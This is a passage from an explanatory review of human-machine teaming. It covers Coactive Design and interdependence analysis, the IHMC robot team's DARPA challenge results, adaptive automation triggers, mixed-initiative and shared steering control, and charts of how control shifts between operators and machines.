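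Supporters of joint activity can reply that the explanations don't really compete. A car that relies on constant watching is badly designed for joint activity, because it leaves the driver with a job that people do poorly, and a car that detects a distracted driver and responds is coordinating better. This is sensible advice to designers, but as an explanation it risks becoming impossible to refute, because any lapse of attention then counts as a design fault. To test it, researchers have to specify in advance what counts as good coordination support and then see whether people still fail with it.

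A simulator experiment could do this. Drivers would supervise a level 2 car until it failed to detect a stopped vehicle, either after five minutes or after 90. Half would have a car that gives no sign of what it has detected. The others would have one that continuously shows which vehicles it has detected and how much difficulty it is having, and alerts them when they look away for too long. The two explanations predict different results:

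| Comparison | If poor coordination is the main cause | If limited vigilance is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Informative car against silent car, after 5 minutes | drivers respond sooner in the informative car | little difference |
| 90 minutes against 5 minutes, in the informative car | little difference | drivers respond much later |

If drivers did better in the informative car at first but lost the advantage by the end, both causes would be contributing. A third group could keep their hands on a wheel that transmits the car's steering, to test whether taking part works better than watching. The researchers should also include people who have used such a car for months, since newcomers may not trust it yet.

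Investigators could use crash records to answer the question for real roads, but they would need to compare many crashes across different designs and know how far each design had been driven. Two crashes can't show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous, let alone why. When the NTSB finished its investigation in March 2026, no federal rule required cars to record data about partial automation in a crash. Such a rule would help most if it required cars to record where the driver was looking and what the car was displaying at the time.

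## How can designers work out what coordination a task needs?

A designer who wants a car or an autopilot to keep people better informed has to decide what it should show, to whom and when. A programmer can't work out what to put on an operator's screen from general advice about teamwork, such as that good teams have clearly defined roles. Johnson and colleagues developed a method for making these decisions, called Coactive Design, and described it in detail in 2014. The designer goes through a task piece by piece, looks for places where people and machines need each other's help or could benefit from it, and then builds the displays and controls needed to support that help.

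Several of the method's developers worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), whose robotics team used it in DARPA competitions in 2013 and 2015.

### Capacity and interdependence

The method starts from capacity, which is everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone. A robot that fetches cans of soda, for example, needs the skills to plan a route, avoid obstacles, open the refrigerator and pick up a can. It has to know where the refrigerator is and what the right can looks like. It also needs enough battery charge and, if somebody wants the soda within 30 seconds, enough speed.

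A robot that lacks any of these is dependent, even if nobody is there to help it. Interdependence is the set of relationships the parties use to manage such gaps and any other help they could usefully give each other.

Some of these relationships are hard, which means the work can't succeed without them. If the soda robot can't open the refrigerator, somebody has to open it. Others are soft, which means they are optional but useful. If the robot can find the can but searches slowly, a person can tell it which shelf to look on. A designer who lists only what a machine can't do will miss the soft relationships.

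Meeting one need can create another. A guide dog gives a blind person a safe path through the streets, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a person who helps the soda robot recognise a can needs a picture of the shelf, and then has to notice when the picture arrives. Designers therefore need to revisit the analysis as the design develops.

### Observability, predictability and directability

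Each relationship that a designer decides to support leads to requirements for observability, predictability and directability. The designer works out what one party must be able to see and anticipate about the other, and what it must be able to influence through commands, suggestions or warnings.

To help the soda robot choose a can, a person has to see the shelf, know that the robot will wait for an answer, and be able to point to the right can. All three kinds of requirement can also apply to the robot. For example, a robot that waits for help has to detect that the person has answered.

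Johnson and colleagues cite a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen in which observability, predictability and directability were all missing. A science team working with a robot in a desert couldn't watch it carry out their commands, so they had trouble telling what had gone wrong. They often didn't understand why the robot had made a decision, and they had no authority over some of its actions.

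Designers aim for only as much of each quality as the chosen relationships need, because more can do harm. If the soda robot also sent its motor temperatures and every route it had considered, the person might overlook the picture of the shelf. Extra controls take time to learn, and people can press them by mistake.

### Interdependence analysis

The designer works out the relationships in an interdependence analysis table. The procedure has eight steps:

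1. Break the task down into small steps.
2. List the capacities that each step requires, including what somebody has to sense, know, decide or do.
3. List the ways the team could do the step. Each has one performer, and everyone else is a possible supporter. With one person and one robot, either the robot performs and the person supports it, or the reverse.
4. Colour each cell to show how well the performer could do the step and how much each supporter could help.
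5. Read off the possible relationships from the colours.
6. For each relationship worth supporting, write down who needs to see, predict or direct what.
7. Choose displays, controls or robot behaviours that meet these requirements.
8. Check the whole table again after every change.

The colours have different meanings for performers and supporters.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
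| Green | can do it alone | could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | can do it, but not with full reliability | could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | has some of the capacity, but not enough | can supply what is missing |
| Red | has no capacity | can't help |

Suppose a robot can lift 50 pounds and has to move something heavier. Its cell is orange, and so is the cell of a person who could take the other end. This relationship is hard because the robot cannot move the object alone. If the robot usually recognises a coffee mug but sometimes makes a mistake, its cell is yellow, and so is the cell of a person who could check. This relationship is soft because the robot can try without the person. If a performer is yellow and all its supporters are red, no one can help it, so the designer has to make it more reliable.

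More than one mechanism can usually meet a requirement. Johnson and colleagues first ask whether a mechanism is sufficient, and then whether it could serve several relationships at once. For instance, regular progress reports would suit both a person who wants to know how far the robot has got and one who is waiting for it to finish.

The last step guards against the substitution myth, since automating one step may remove information that a person was using at another.

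### A robot that can't tell whether it can pass

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an example from a 2001 thesis by the robotics researcher Fong. A robot drives across open ground while a person supervises from a distance. It can steer around obstacles, but it isn't fully reliable at judging whether it could drive over one. In Fong's scheme, called collaborative control, the robot can ask the person questions such as "Are these rocks?" and "Can I drive through?" If no answer comes in time, the robot decides for itself.

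The robot is rated yellow for interpreting obstacles because its judgement is not fully reliable, and the person is rated yellow as a supporter because they could make that judgement more reliable. To support this relationship, the design must meet three requirements.

| Quality | Requirement | Fong's mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | the person can see the obstacle | a picture on a handheld computer |
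| Predictability | the robot asks for help before going on when it is unsure | a question that appears whenever the robot is uncertain |
| Directability | the person's judgement changes what the robot does | a choice of yes or no that determines its next move |

Rechecking the table would reveal new needs. Because the robot goes ahead if nobody answers, the person has to know how long they have to reply, as the engineer did with the seabed arm's countdown. The robot also has to recognise when it is unsure, a capacity that is easy to leave out of the table. Otherwise it could confidently mistake a boulder for a bush and go ahead without asking.

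The colours show that the person could help, but not whether a question is worth the interruption. That depends on how much better the person's judgement is:

(chance that the robot is wrong − chance that the person is wrong) × time lost by a mistake > time the question takes

Suppose the robot is wrong about 20 percent of the doubtful obstacles, the person is wrong about 5 percent, a mistake wastes ten minutes and a question takes 20 seconds. Asking then prevents an average of 90 seconds of delay, much more than the question takes. If the robot were wrong only 8 percent of the time, asking would prevent 18 seconds of delay, slightly less than the question takes, so the robot might as well guess.

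In Fong's approach, a person helps the robot perceive and decide. Coactive Design extends this help to any part of the work, including sensing and acting, and lets the machine help the person too.

### Picking up a hose

DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013 was a much larger trial. Twenty-six teams from eight countries remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas. The robot had to walk over mud, hills and debris; pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve; and get into a vehicle, drive it and get out again. Each team faced five versions of each task and had 30 minutes per attempt.

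DARPA delayed all signals by at least half a second. It also rewarded teams for sending less data, to encourage them to make their robots autonomous. The IHMC team chose to send more data so that its operator could stay involved, and accepted the penalty.

The team made an interdependence table for picking up the hose. Its most important rows led to four different decisions.

| Step | Robot | Operator | Decision |
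|---|---|---|---|
| Taking footsteps | has to balance by itself | can hardly help, because of the delay | put a lot of effort into reliable walking |
| Recognising the hose | can't | can do it easily from the video | leave it to the operator |
| Positioning the hand | can, but not reliably | can, but not reliably | let either do it, with help from the other |
| Checking the grip | can't | can, with a good enough view | let the operator look from any side |

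When the robot picks up the hose from a table, its hand covers the hose, so its camera can't show whether the grip is good. The team therefore built a three-dimensional model of the scene that the operator could view from any angle. The operator changed the viewpoint an average of 34 times per hose run and gave 87 percent of on-screen commands through this model instead of the live video beside it.

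The operator told the robot where the hose was by dragging a virtual hose onto the picture of the real one. If the two later drifted apart, the operator could see that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong, and could correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. The team made 34 such adjustments. The virtual hose met two requirements, since it made the robot's error visible and let the operator correct it.

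A virtual arm showed where the real arm would go before it moved, in green if the robot could reach that position and in red if it couldn't. The operator used it for 99 percent of arm commands. For the other 1 percent, the operator set individual joints directly. This was slow and awkward, but without it the team would have failed three of the five hose runs. How often people use a control is therefore a poor guide to whether they need it.

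### Three versions of a script

The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose. It recorded the actions from a successful attempt as a script and had the robot replay them from start to finish. This kept failing. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either.

In the second version, the robot played the script one step at a time and showed the operator each action before carrying it out. The operator could now spot a bad grip in advance but could do little about it, because any failure meant abandoning the attempt and recording a new script. The third version also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

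Johnson and colleagues point out that the interdependence table indicated what might go wrong with the first version. They don't make clear whether the team had filled in the relevant rows before writing the script. If it had, the table didn't prevent the mistake; otherwise, the table explained the failure only in hindsight.

The team used the third version in the competition. It ran 50 scripts over the five hose runs, and half of the scripts needed no intervention. In an average run, the operator paused the scripts nine times to check on them and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time by trying again, making adjustments or using a different approach.

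Recovery matters so much because failures add up over a long task. With eight failures in 50, a script worked 84 percent of the time. If failures were independent, the chance of getting through a run of ten scripts without one would be

0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

or about one run in six. To get through nine runs in ten without any failure, each script would have to work about 99 percent of the time. The team found it easier to build a way of recovering than to make the scripts that reliable.

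### Why the score is weak evidence

The IHMC team won the virtual challenge with 52 of a possible 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) third with 34. Both IHMC's robot and Worcester's fell 12 times. This fits Johnson and colleagues' explanation that their team did well because it could recover from trouble rather than avoid it.

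But the result is weak evidence that Coactive Design caused the win. There was no control group of similar engineers building a system for the same tasks without the method. The method's inventors also chose which parts of their own work to describe. The teams differed in skill and experience, and better walking software or a better operator could easily account for a 13-point lead.

The team's own final report, IHMC's *Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response with a Humanoid Robot* (2017), gives another explanation. The engineers had written their software so that one program could crash and restart without bringing down the robot, which the report calls a major reason for their success. The operators also practised on courses with steeper hills and a heavier hose connector than they expected.

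Like IHMC, TRACLabs relied on its operator, keeping them involved as much as possible, but it came fourth with 30 points. Involving people wasn't enough to win. IHMC may have involved them in better ways, but we can't tell that from the scores alone.

The history of the script is better evidence, because the robot, the task and the team stayed the same while the support for coordination changed. It would be stronger if the team had counted how often the first two versions failed. It is also better evidence for the displays and controls than for the table that led to them. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have devised the same mechanisms without their method, and claim only that it offers a repeatable way to find and judge them.

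### The 2015 finals

In the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, real robots had an hour to complete eight tasks, which included driving a vehicle, getting out of it, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. IHMC came second. Its robot fell twice on the first day, but on the second day it finished all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

The first fall was a failure of observability. The robot's ankles couldn't bend far enough for a long step down from a cinder block unless the operator first changed its posture. The team knew how to do this but didn't realise that this step required it. The virtual arm of 2013 had turned red when a position was out of reach, and a similar warning for footsteps might have prevented the fall. The second fall, on the stairs, happened because the team was rushing, its stair-climbing software had a bug, and the robot was shaking, probably from damage in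 the first fall.

Four people ran the robot, but only one gave it commands. A co-pilot read out a checklist based on mistakes from earlier practice runs and watched for new ones, while two others planned the order of the run. According to IHMC, data from the finals showed that a co-pilot can prevent many failures. A table with one column for the robot and one for "the operator" would not have shown this relationship, because it was between two people.

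For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues from a rival team collected voluntary reports from many of the teams and studied the videos. The leading Atlas teams divided the work in similar ways. Operators pointed out objects in the robot's images, the robot planned its own walking and kept its balance, and operators could correct its footsteps. No robot in the finals was fully autonomous or entirely under remote control.

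This is good evidence that intermediate automation suited such tasks in 2015, since teams with different approaches to design all arrived at it. It also weakens the case for crediting Coactive Design with IHMC's second place, because teams that shared so much can't owe their different results mainly to how they divided the work. The machines also differed. The winning robot, from the Korean team KAIST, had both legs and wheels, which worked very well on flat floors, while IHMC's Atlas had only legs.

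All six top teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that operators were responsible for the robots' good performance and for many of their failures. They recommended simple screens with few choices, and suggested the best interface might be "a large green go button and a much larger red STOP button".

However, they also found that operators wanted to control their robots at many levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch quickly between those levels. IHMC's rarely used joint controls show why two buttons wouldn't have been enough. A designer can meet both demands by keeping the main screen simple and putting the finer controls one step away.

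Atkeson and colleagues' team supported its operator in a simple way. Its robot estimated the forces acting on it and froze when it was about to push itself over. This gave the operator enough time to step in, and it prevented several falls in practice and in the competition.

Norton, Ober and colleagues compared the teams more systematically in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017). They measured task attempts, times and critical incidents, and correlated these with how each team's operators worked with their robot. Teams tended to perform better when they balanced the abilities of the operator and the robot, and when operators could see combined sensor data from different viewpoints. IHMC's movable view of the scene was one such display. Because the study compares many teams, it is stronger evidence than one team's account. But its findings are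 correlations, and the best-prepared teams may have had both better displays and better robots.

### Reusing what designers learn

Engineers have since applied Coactive Design elsewhere. In *Coactive Design in Systems Engineering* (2021), Tai built it into a longer engineering process and demonstrated this with a search and rescue system. At the US Naval Postgraduate School, Drake and co-authors used interdependence analysis to derive requirements for a Marine Corps mission in which a crewed aircraft launches an uncrewed one. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), the method shaped the screens that expert operators use to write and supervise a humanoid robot's behaviours. Engineers evidently find the method usable, but these projects don't show that it produces better systems than another method would.

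A table describes one task and one team, so the next project needs a new one. After the finals, IHMC avoided some of this repetition by applying the lesson of the hose script to all its automatic behaviours. An operator who sees that the robot has planned a bad footstep can pause the behaviour, move the footstep and let the robot continue.

Team design patterns, which Van Diggelen and colleagues introduced in 2019, are a more general way to reuse solutions. Each pattern has a diagram and a list of its requirements for each party, its advantages and its disadvantages. A separate interaction design pattern describes how the parties exchange information and authority at a particular moment.

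*Designing by Degree* develops such patterns for a naval operator who supervises several uncrewed boats. In one pattern, the system proposes tasks and the operator chooses among them. In another, the operator sets goals, the system starts work by itself, and the operator can overrule it only afterwards. Two naval experts tried a screen for each pattern in a scenario that grew more urgent, and found that each had strengths in different situations.

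The researchers therefore combined them. In the mixed pattern, the system gathers and interprets information without being asked, then ranks possible actions and explains its reasons. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself but checks with the operator before anything that affects safety or could escalate a conflict. Two further experts confirmed that they wanted different amounts of automation at different stages. Feedback from four experts in total is enough to improve a draft, but it can't show that anyone would control the boats better.

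The mixed pattern also has a weakness that an interdependence analysis should catch. The pattern lets the system take a safety-critical action once the operator approves or a visible countdown runs out. The researchers call this "human-approved execution", but silence counts as approval, as it did with the seabed arm, so a boat could take an escalatory step because its operator was busy with another boat.

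### Checking whether the coordination works

Designers can use rules of thumb to look for gaps in a design before building it. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew 14 such rules from research on displays, human factors and computer science. They organised their approach around five things a team has to do: detect events, make sense of them, adapt, shift perspective and coordinate. Going through 14 rules is much quicker than filling in a large table. But general rules can't show the needs of a specific task, such as an operator's need to see behind a robot's hand, so they work better as a check on an analysis than as a replacement for it.

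Once a system is running, researchers can measure how much the parties' actions really depend on each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) uses a definition from automated planning, in which every action has conditions that it requires and effects that it makes true. Two actions by different parties are interdependent if

effects of one party's action ⊆ conditions required by the other party's later action

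where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If one cook puts down an onion that another then picks up, the second action depended on the first. The measure calls this constructive only if the onion ends up where the goal requires and the cooks aren't just passing it back and forth. A team could score well on a task with hardly any constructive interdependence, which would mean that its members were working side by side and not together.

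This measure is objective and a program can calculate it, but it would probably miss much of what made the hose scripts work. When the operator marked the position of the hose, the robot needed that information for its next action, so the measure would count it. When the operator paused a script, looked at the grip and found nothing wrong, no condition for the robot's next action had changed, so the measure would leave out most of the nine pauses per run.

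Joint activity testing, which Morey and Rayo helped to develop, measures how well people and a machine perform together on cases that range from easy to difficult, including some in which the machine performs badly. Researchers compare performance across the range rather than reducing it to a single average.

An average can hide the most important difference between two designs. Suppose operators make 100 attempts to grasp a hose, and the robot's estimate of the hose's position is right in 90 of them and wrong in ten. With a simple display, operators succeed in all 90 attempts where the estimate is right and in none where it is wrong. With a display that helps them check the estimate, they succeed in 83 of the 90, because checking takes time, and in seven of the ten. Both designs have a success rate of 90%, but the second is better where a failed grasp is dangerous or where the estimate will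 be wrong more often than in the test.

### Are the tables worth the effort?

Critics can object that interdependence analysis takes a lot of work. In a team of n members, any of the n could perform a step with the others as supporters, so each capacity needs n × n cells:

cells to judge = number of capacities × n²

A task with 40 capacities needs 160 judgements for one person and one robot, and 1,000 for a team of five. The designer must review them again whenever the design changes. The judgements can also depend on conditions. IHMC's robot could cross flat ground almost unaided but needed its operator's attention in mud and debris, so "walking" may need several rows.

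Designers can reduce this by leaving out arrangements that nobody would use and by starting with the steps most likely to fail. Filling in the table may also save more work than it takes. IHMC had nine months to prepare for the virtual challenge, and by having the operator recognize the hose, the team avoided writing software that would have done it less reliably. But the table doesn't show how much effort a relationship takes once it is in use. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't directly address coordination costs, the last of the ten challenges for making machines team players.

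A more serious objection is that the colours rest on judgement. Almost nothing is perfectly reliable, so a cautious analyst could colour nearly every performer yellow. A robot that recognises 99 mugs in 100 gets the same colour as one that recognises 60, although the first may need no help. Choosing the mechanisms also depends on judgement, and Johnson and colleagues expect this to remain "more of an art than a science". *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes Coactive Design as promising but still hard to put into practice.

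Levels of automation have this problem too, since Jamieson and Skraaning found that they could justify almost any ranking of their nuclear plant scenarios. An interdependence table at least divides the judgement into small claims that other people can dispute. An engineer who doubts that a robot can position its hand can test that one claim, but it is hard to know what test would show that a whole robot is at level 6 rather than level 5.

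Two analysts could colour the same table separately and compare results to see how much the colours depend on the analyst. Where they disagree, or where a mistake would be serious, they could measure the success rate and write it in the cell. An entry such as "42 of 50 scripts worked, with an operator correcting them" is more useful to the next designer than a yellow cell.

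## How can control be shared or shifted while the work is under way?

IHMC's robot needed much more help from its operator in mud and debris than on flat ground, so no fixed division of the work would have suited both terrains. Engineers have developed four ways to change or blend control during a task. The table shows how each would work for an operator supervising a drone and a ground robot that are searching the same area.

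| Method | How it works | With the ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive automation | the machine changes who does a task when some measure crosses a limit | the robot starts planning its own route when the operator is overloaded |
| Mixed-initiative interaction | either party can start, question or take over a step | the robot asks about an obstacle, or the operator breaks in to suggest another road |
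| Shared control | both act on the same control at once | the joystick pushes gently away from a ditch while the operator steers |
| Delegation by plays | the person calls a named plan and adjusts its details | the operator calls "search the village" but rules out one street |

Adaptive automation is one form of adjustable autonomy, the idea that a machine's freedom to act can change during a job, whoever makes the change. Researchers call automation adaptable when only the person can make the change.

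### What triggers a change?

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists five kinds of trigger for shifting control between person and machine. The simplest is an event. For example, an aircraft might switch on all its defences when an attack run begins. This works only for events that somebody foresaw, and it doesn't depend on whether the pilot is coping. The machine can also measure the operator's performance, or physical signs of strain such as changes in heartbeat. It can use a model that predicts when people in general will struggle, or combine several of these methods.

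One experiment tested a trigger for automation based on the person's performance. Sixteen young adults supervised a simulated drone and ground robot in five-minute missions. They identified targets in the drone's pictures, steered the robot around obstacles, answered radio calls and watched a map for icons that moved. In one condition, a program took over identifying targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over at that point only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes.

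| After the halfway point | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, as people rated it (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The aid clearly helped. People also noticed about 35 percent more changes with the adaptive version than with the fixed one, a significant difference. (One passage in the paper gives 54 percent, which doesn't match the paper's own figures.) The two versions did not differ significantly on the questions.

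But the adaptive rule can't explain most of its apparent advantage, because it hardly ever made a difference. Each person flew four missions in the adaptive condition, 64 in total, and the program stayed off in only four of them. In the other 60, people got the same aid at the same moment as in the fixed condition. Even if people had noticed every change in those four missions and would otherwise have noticed none, the average would have risen by only

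4/64 × 100 = 6.25 percentage points

which is less than half of the 14.9 points between the two versions. The rest must come from chance or from some other difference between the conditions.

Physical signs could in theory show that an operator is struggling before performance drops. Russell, in *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, used them to decide when to help people control simulated combat drones, and reported 67 percent higher mission effectiveness. This gain doesn't show that the timing mattered unless the same help did less good at other times. It is also hard to estimate workload reliably from physical signs. *A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction* covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 that used machine learning to estimate workload. About 28 percent trained their models on ratings that people gave afterwards, so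 the models learned to predict how busy people remembered being.

The broadest recent summary, Jessica Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025), is more favourable. It pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.50, compared with fixed automation or manual work. Automation triggered by the operator's state did best, and automation triggered by performance did worst. In experiments by Sauer and co-workers, which the paper cites, performance triggers sometimes left people more tired and anxious, perhaps because they felt reprimanded when the machine took over after a mistake. But the paper doesn't list its 35 studies, and its bibliography has only 22 entries, so other researchers can't check the averages. The comparison also mixes fixed automation with manual work, which makes it hard to tell how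 much of the benefit comes from adapting and how much from having any automation at all.

### Who decides?

In adaptive automation, the machine both detects the need for a change and makes it, whereas in mixed-initiative interaction one party can propose a change and the other can refuse it. James Allen, Curry Guinn and Eric Horvitz set out the idea of mixed-initiative interaction in 1999, and Allen distinguished several degrees of initiative. A machine may only volunteer information, or it may also start a side conversation to clarify something, as Fong's robot did when it asked about rocks. With more initiative, it leads on subtasks agreed in advance. At the highest degree, the parties negotiate who leads as they work.

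Horvitz's LookOut program shows how a machine can decide whether to act, ask or keep quiet. It read a person's email, estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule a meeting, and weighed the benefit of helping against the cost of being wrong. Suppose that creating the right calendar entry saves 20 seconds, removing an unwanted one wastes 40, and answering a question takes 5. If p is the chance that the person wants the entry, the average number of seconds saved is

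acting: 20p − 40(1 − p)

asking first: 20p − 5

doing nothing: 0

The program should do nothing when p is below 25 percent, act at once when p is above 87.5 percent, and ask in between. The drawbacks of each choice depend on the situation, because a question that takes five seconds at a desk could be dangerous while someone is landing an aircraft.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared a machine that suggests a change in who does a task with one that imposes it. Twenty-four US Army pilots, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours, used a desktop simulator in which they watched warning lights, retuned radios, kept a marker on target and balanced fuel tanks. The machine estimated their workload from the tasks in progress, because Vogl and colleagues did not think it was feasible yet to estimate it reliably from physical signals. In half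 of the sessions, the machine suggested taking over a task when the estimate was high and giving one back when it was low, and the pilot could accept or ignore the suggestion. In the rest, the machine made these changes itself, and the pilot could neither refuse nor reverse them. Half of the sessions also had a panel that showed the workload estimate and the limits that triggered a change.

The researchers froze the simulator from time to time to ask the pilots what was happening and what would happen next. The table gives the average scores for the two kinds of question, where 1 is perfect.

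| | Suggests, no panel | Suggests, panel | Imposes, no panel | Imposes, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the present | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Predicting what comes next | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Efficiency at multitasking | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Pilots understood the situation much better when they made the decisions themselves. The questions may explain part of this, because one asked which tasks had been automated, and a pilot who had just set the automation would know the answer. But pilots do need to know this, and many automation surprises begin when they lose track of it. The experiment also used a harsh version of imposed control, and a machine that acts first but lets the pilot reverse the change might do less harm.

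In Vogl and colleagues' experiment, pilots on average predicted better and multitasked more efficiently with the panel than without it, and rated their workload about the same. These results don't support the paper's advice to hide the panel by default, which Vogl and colleagues give because, they say, it raised workload and made pilots worse at predicting. The experiment is still good evidence for letting pilots decide.

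When a person is unconscious or too busy to answer a request for consent, the machine needs some authority of its own. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, point out that a "pull up" warning from an aircraft's ground proximity system effectively puts the machine in charge, because the pilot has no realistic alternative to obeying.

### What a switch costs

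Every handover takes attention, whoever starts it. The person has to notice the change, find out the state of the task and adjust their plans. When the task comes back, they have to do this again. A temporary handover is therefore worthwhile only if

minutes handed over × attention saved per minute > attention spent on both switches

Suppose that letting a machine manage the fuel tanks saves a pilot 6 seconds of attention a minute, but the pilot needs 15 seconds to adjust each time control switches. Handing the task over and taking it back then uses 30 seconds, so the pilot gains only if the machine keeps the task for more than five minutes. A machine that took over at every brief rise in workload would make the pilot busier.

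If the same workload limit is used for taking a task over and for giving it back, a pilot whose workload hovers around that limit might get the task back every few seconds. One remedy is to set separate limits, as Vogl and colleagues did. Waiting to see whether a rise in workload lasts also prevents needless switches, but it delays help. Parasuraman and colleagues avoided the problem because their program, once on, stayed on until the mission ended, so their results don't include any drawbacks of taking a task back.

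### Two parties on one steering wheel

Shared control avoids handovers because the person and the machine both act on the controls throughout. In the version David Abbink and others developed for cars, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the angle the machine has calculated. The driver feels the push and can follow or resist it. With such a control in the China Airlines 747, a pilot holding it would have felt the autopilot's growing correction, which the captain didn't notice.

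Frank Flemisch and co-workers compared sharing control with a machine to riding a horse. A rider can keep a tight rein and direct each movement, or loosen the rein and let the horse find the path, and both can feel what the other wants. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024) explain how this became a design for cars, in which a tight rein corresponds to a mode with less automation and a loose rein to one with more. They warn against offering every mode that is technically possible, because drivers can distinguish only a limited number.

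In 2005, Griffiths and Gillespie tested a motorised steering wheel with 11 people in a driving simulator. Its help improved lane following by at least 30 percent. It also either reduced how much people needed to look at the road by 29 percent, which is a large effect, or let them respond 18 milliseconds faster to sounds in a second task, which is a tiny one. These averages can't show how people cope when the machine pushes the wrong way.

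A simple model shows who prevails in a disagreement. Each party acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards its preferred angle, and a stiffer spring pulls harder for each degree that the wheel is off. Ignoring the forces from the tyres, the wheel settles at

angle = (driver's stiffness × driver's angle + machine's stiffness × machine's angle) / (driver's stiffness + machine's stiffness)

Suppose the driver wants to turn the wheel 10 degrees left to give a cyclist more room, while the machine is steering straight ahead. If the driver's arms are three times as stiff as the machine's control of the wheel, the wheel settles at 7.5 degrees. By tensing their arms until they are nine times as stiff, the driver can turn it to 9 degrees. The effort this takes lets the driver feel that the machine is steering toward a different angle.

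A compromise can also be worse than either plan. Suppose a fallen branch lies in the middle of the road, and the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid it while the machine steers 10 degrees right. If both hold the wheel with equal stiffness, it stays at zero and the car hits the branch.

Designers can prevent a stalemate between the driver and the steering motor by limiting the motor's torque. If the limit is 2 newton-metres, a driver who applies that much extra effort can still steer to exactly the angle they want. But a drowsy driver slumped against the wheel can also override the machine. The limit determines whether the driver or the machine prevails, and designers have to set it before they know which will be right.

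### Calling a play

Shared control suits continuous movements such as steering, but an operator can't hold the controls of eight robots at once. In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that people delegate to machines the way a coach delegates to an American football team. The coach calls a play, a plan that everyone has practised, and the players work out the details.

To share control, the person and the machine need a common description of the job, broken down into tasks and smaller tasks. An operator can order "search the village" and leave everything else to the machine, or also specify which robot goes first, which street to avoid and when to finish. The machine checks whether the plan is feasible and fills in whatever the operator left open. Operators decide how much to delegate each time, so they can give a short order when they are busy or detailed instructions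 when they are worried.

Miller and Parasuraman saw that if a system has to reach a given standard, an operator who gives fewer instructions does less work but finds the machine less predictable. Blocks World tested the same trade-off between burden and opacity. Plays let the operator choose a different balance for each order, but they don't remove the trade-off.

Parasuraman and co-workers tested plays in 2005 with a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against the same number of opponents, using plays, direct control of where individual robots went, or both. People did best when they could use both, though their workload rose slightly. IHMC similarly found that its joint controls were essential, though rarely used. A play saves effort only when somebody has prepared one that fits the situation. If none fits, the operator has to go back to giving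 detailed orders, possibly at the busiest moment.

### Charting when control shifts

Lundberg and Johansson's Joint Control Framework adds a chart that shows what happens from one minute to the next, which a level of automation or a table of tasks doesn't. The chart resembles a musical score, with time running from left to right. Its six lines represent what a person or machine is dealing with, from physical objects at the bottom, through plans and trade-offs, to the goals of the work and the kind of situation it is. The analyst marks each point at which a person or machine perceives, decides or acts.

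One example is a planned system for managing drones over a city. The controller sees a map of congestion, judges that there is too much and lowers a limit on a slider. The machine then refuses some flights permission to take off. On the chart, all three of the controller's marks are on the line for trade-offs. If the designer removes the slider, the controller still judges congestion as a whole but has to act by cancelling individual flights. The chart shows this difference as a gap between two lines, and the controller has to work out how each cancelled flight will affect total congestion.

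Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, use these charts to design a machine that consults an air traffic controller before it reaches the limits of its authority. In their example, two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. The machine's best solution is to turn one of them slightly right, but that would bring the aircraft too near the neighbouring controller's airspace, and only a person can ask for permission. Turning left is safe but makes the flight longer.

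The machine asks the controller whether the aircraft may fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the boundary than the rules allow, and adds that it has detected no conflicting traffic there. The controller can answer this without working out the manoeuvre, but would have to study the whole conflict if asked whether to turn the aircraft left or right. The machine also monitors how busy the controller is and looks for a good moment to ask, early enough to leave a fixed minimum time for the answer. If it finds no such moment, or gets no reply, it turns the aircraft left.

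This method handles a lack of response better than the countdown on the seabed arm, because the aircraft only flies a few extra miles if the controller doesn't respond. It needs a safe fallback, and Nylin and colleagues restrict it to situations that aren't critical. The machine must also judge correctly when the controller is free, which is the same difficulty as in adaptive automation.

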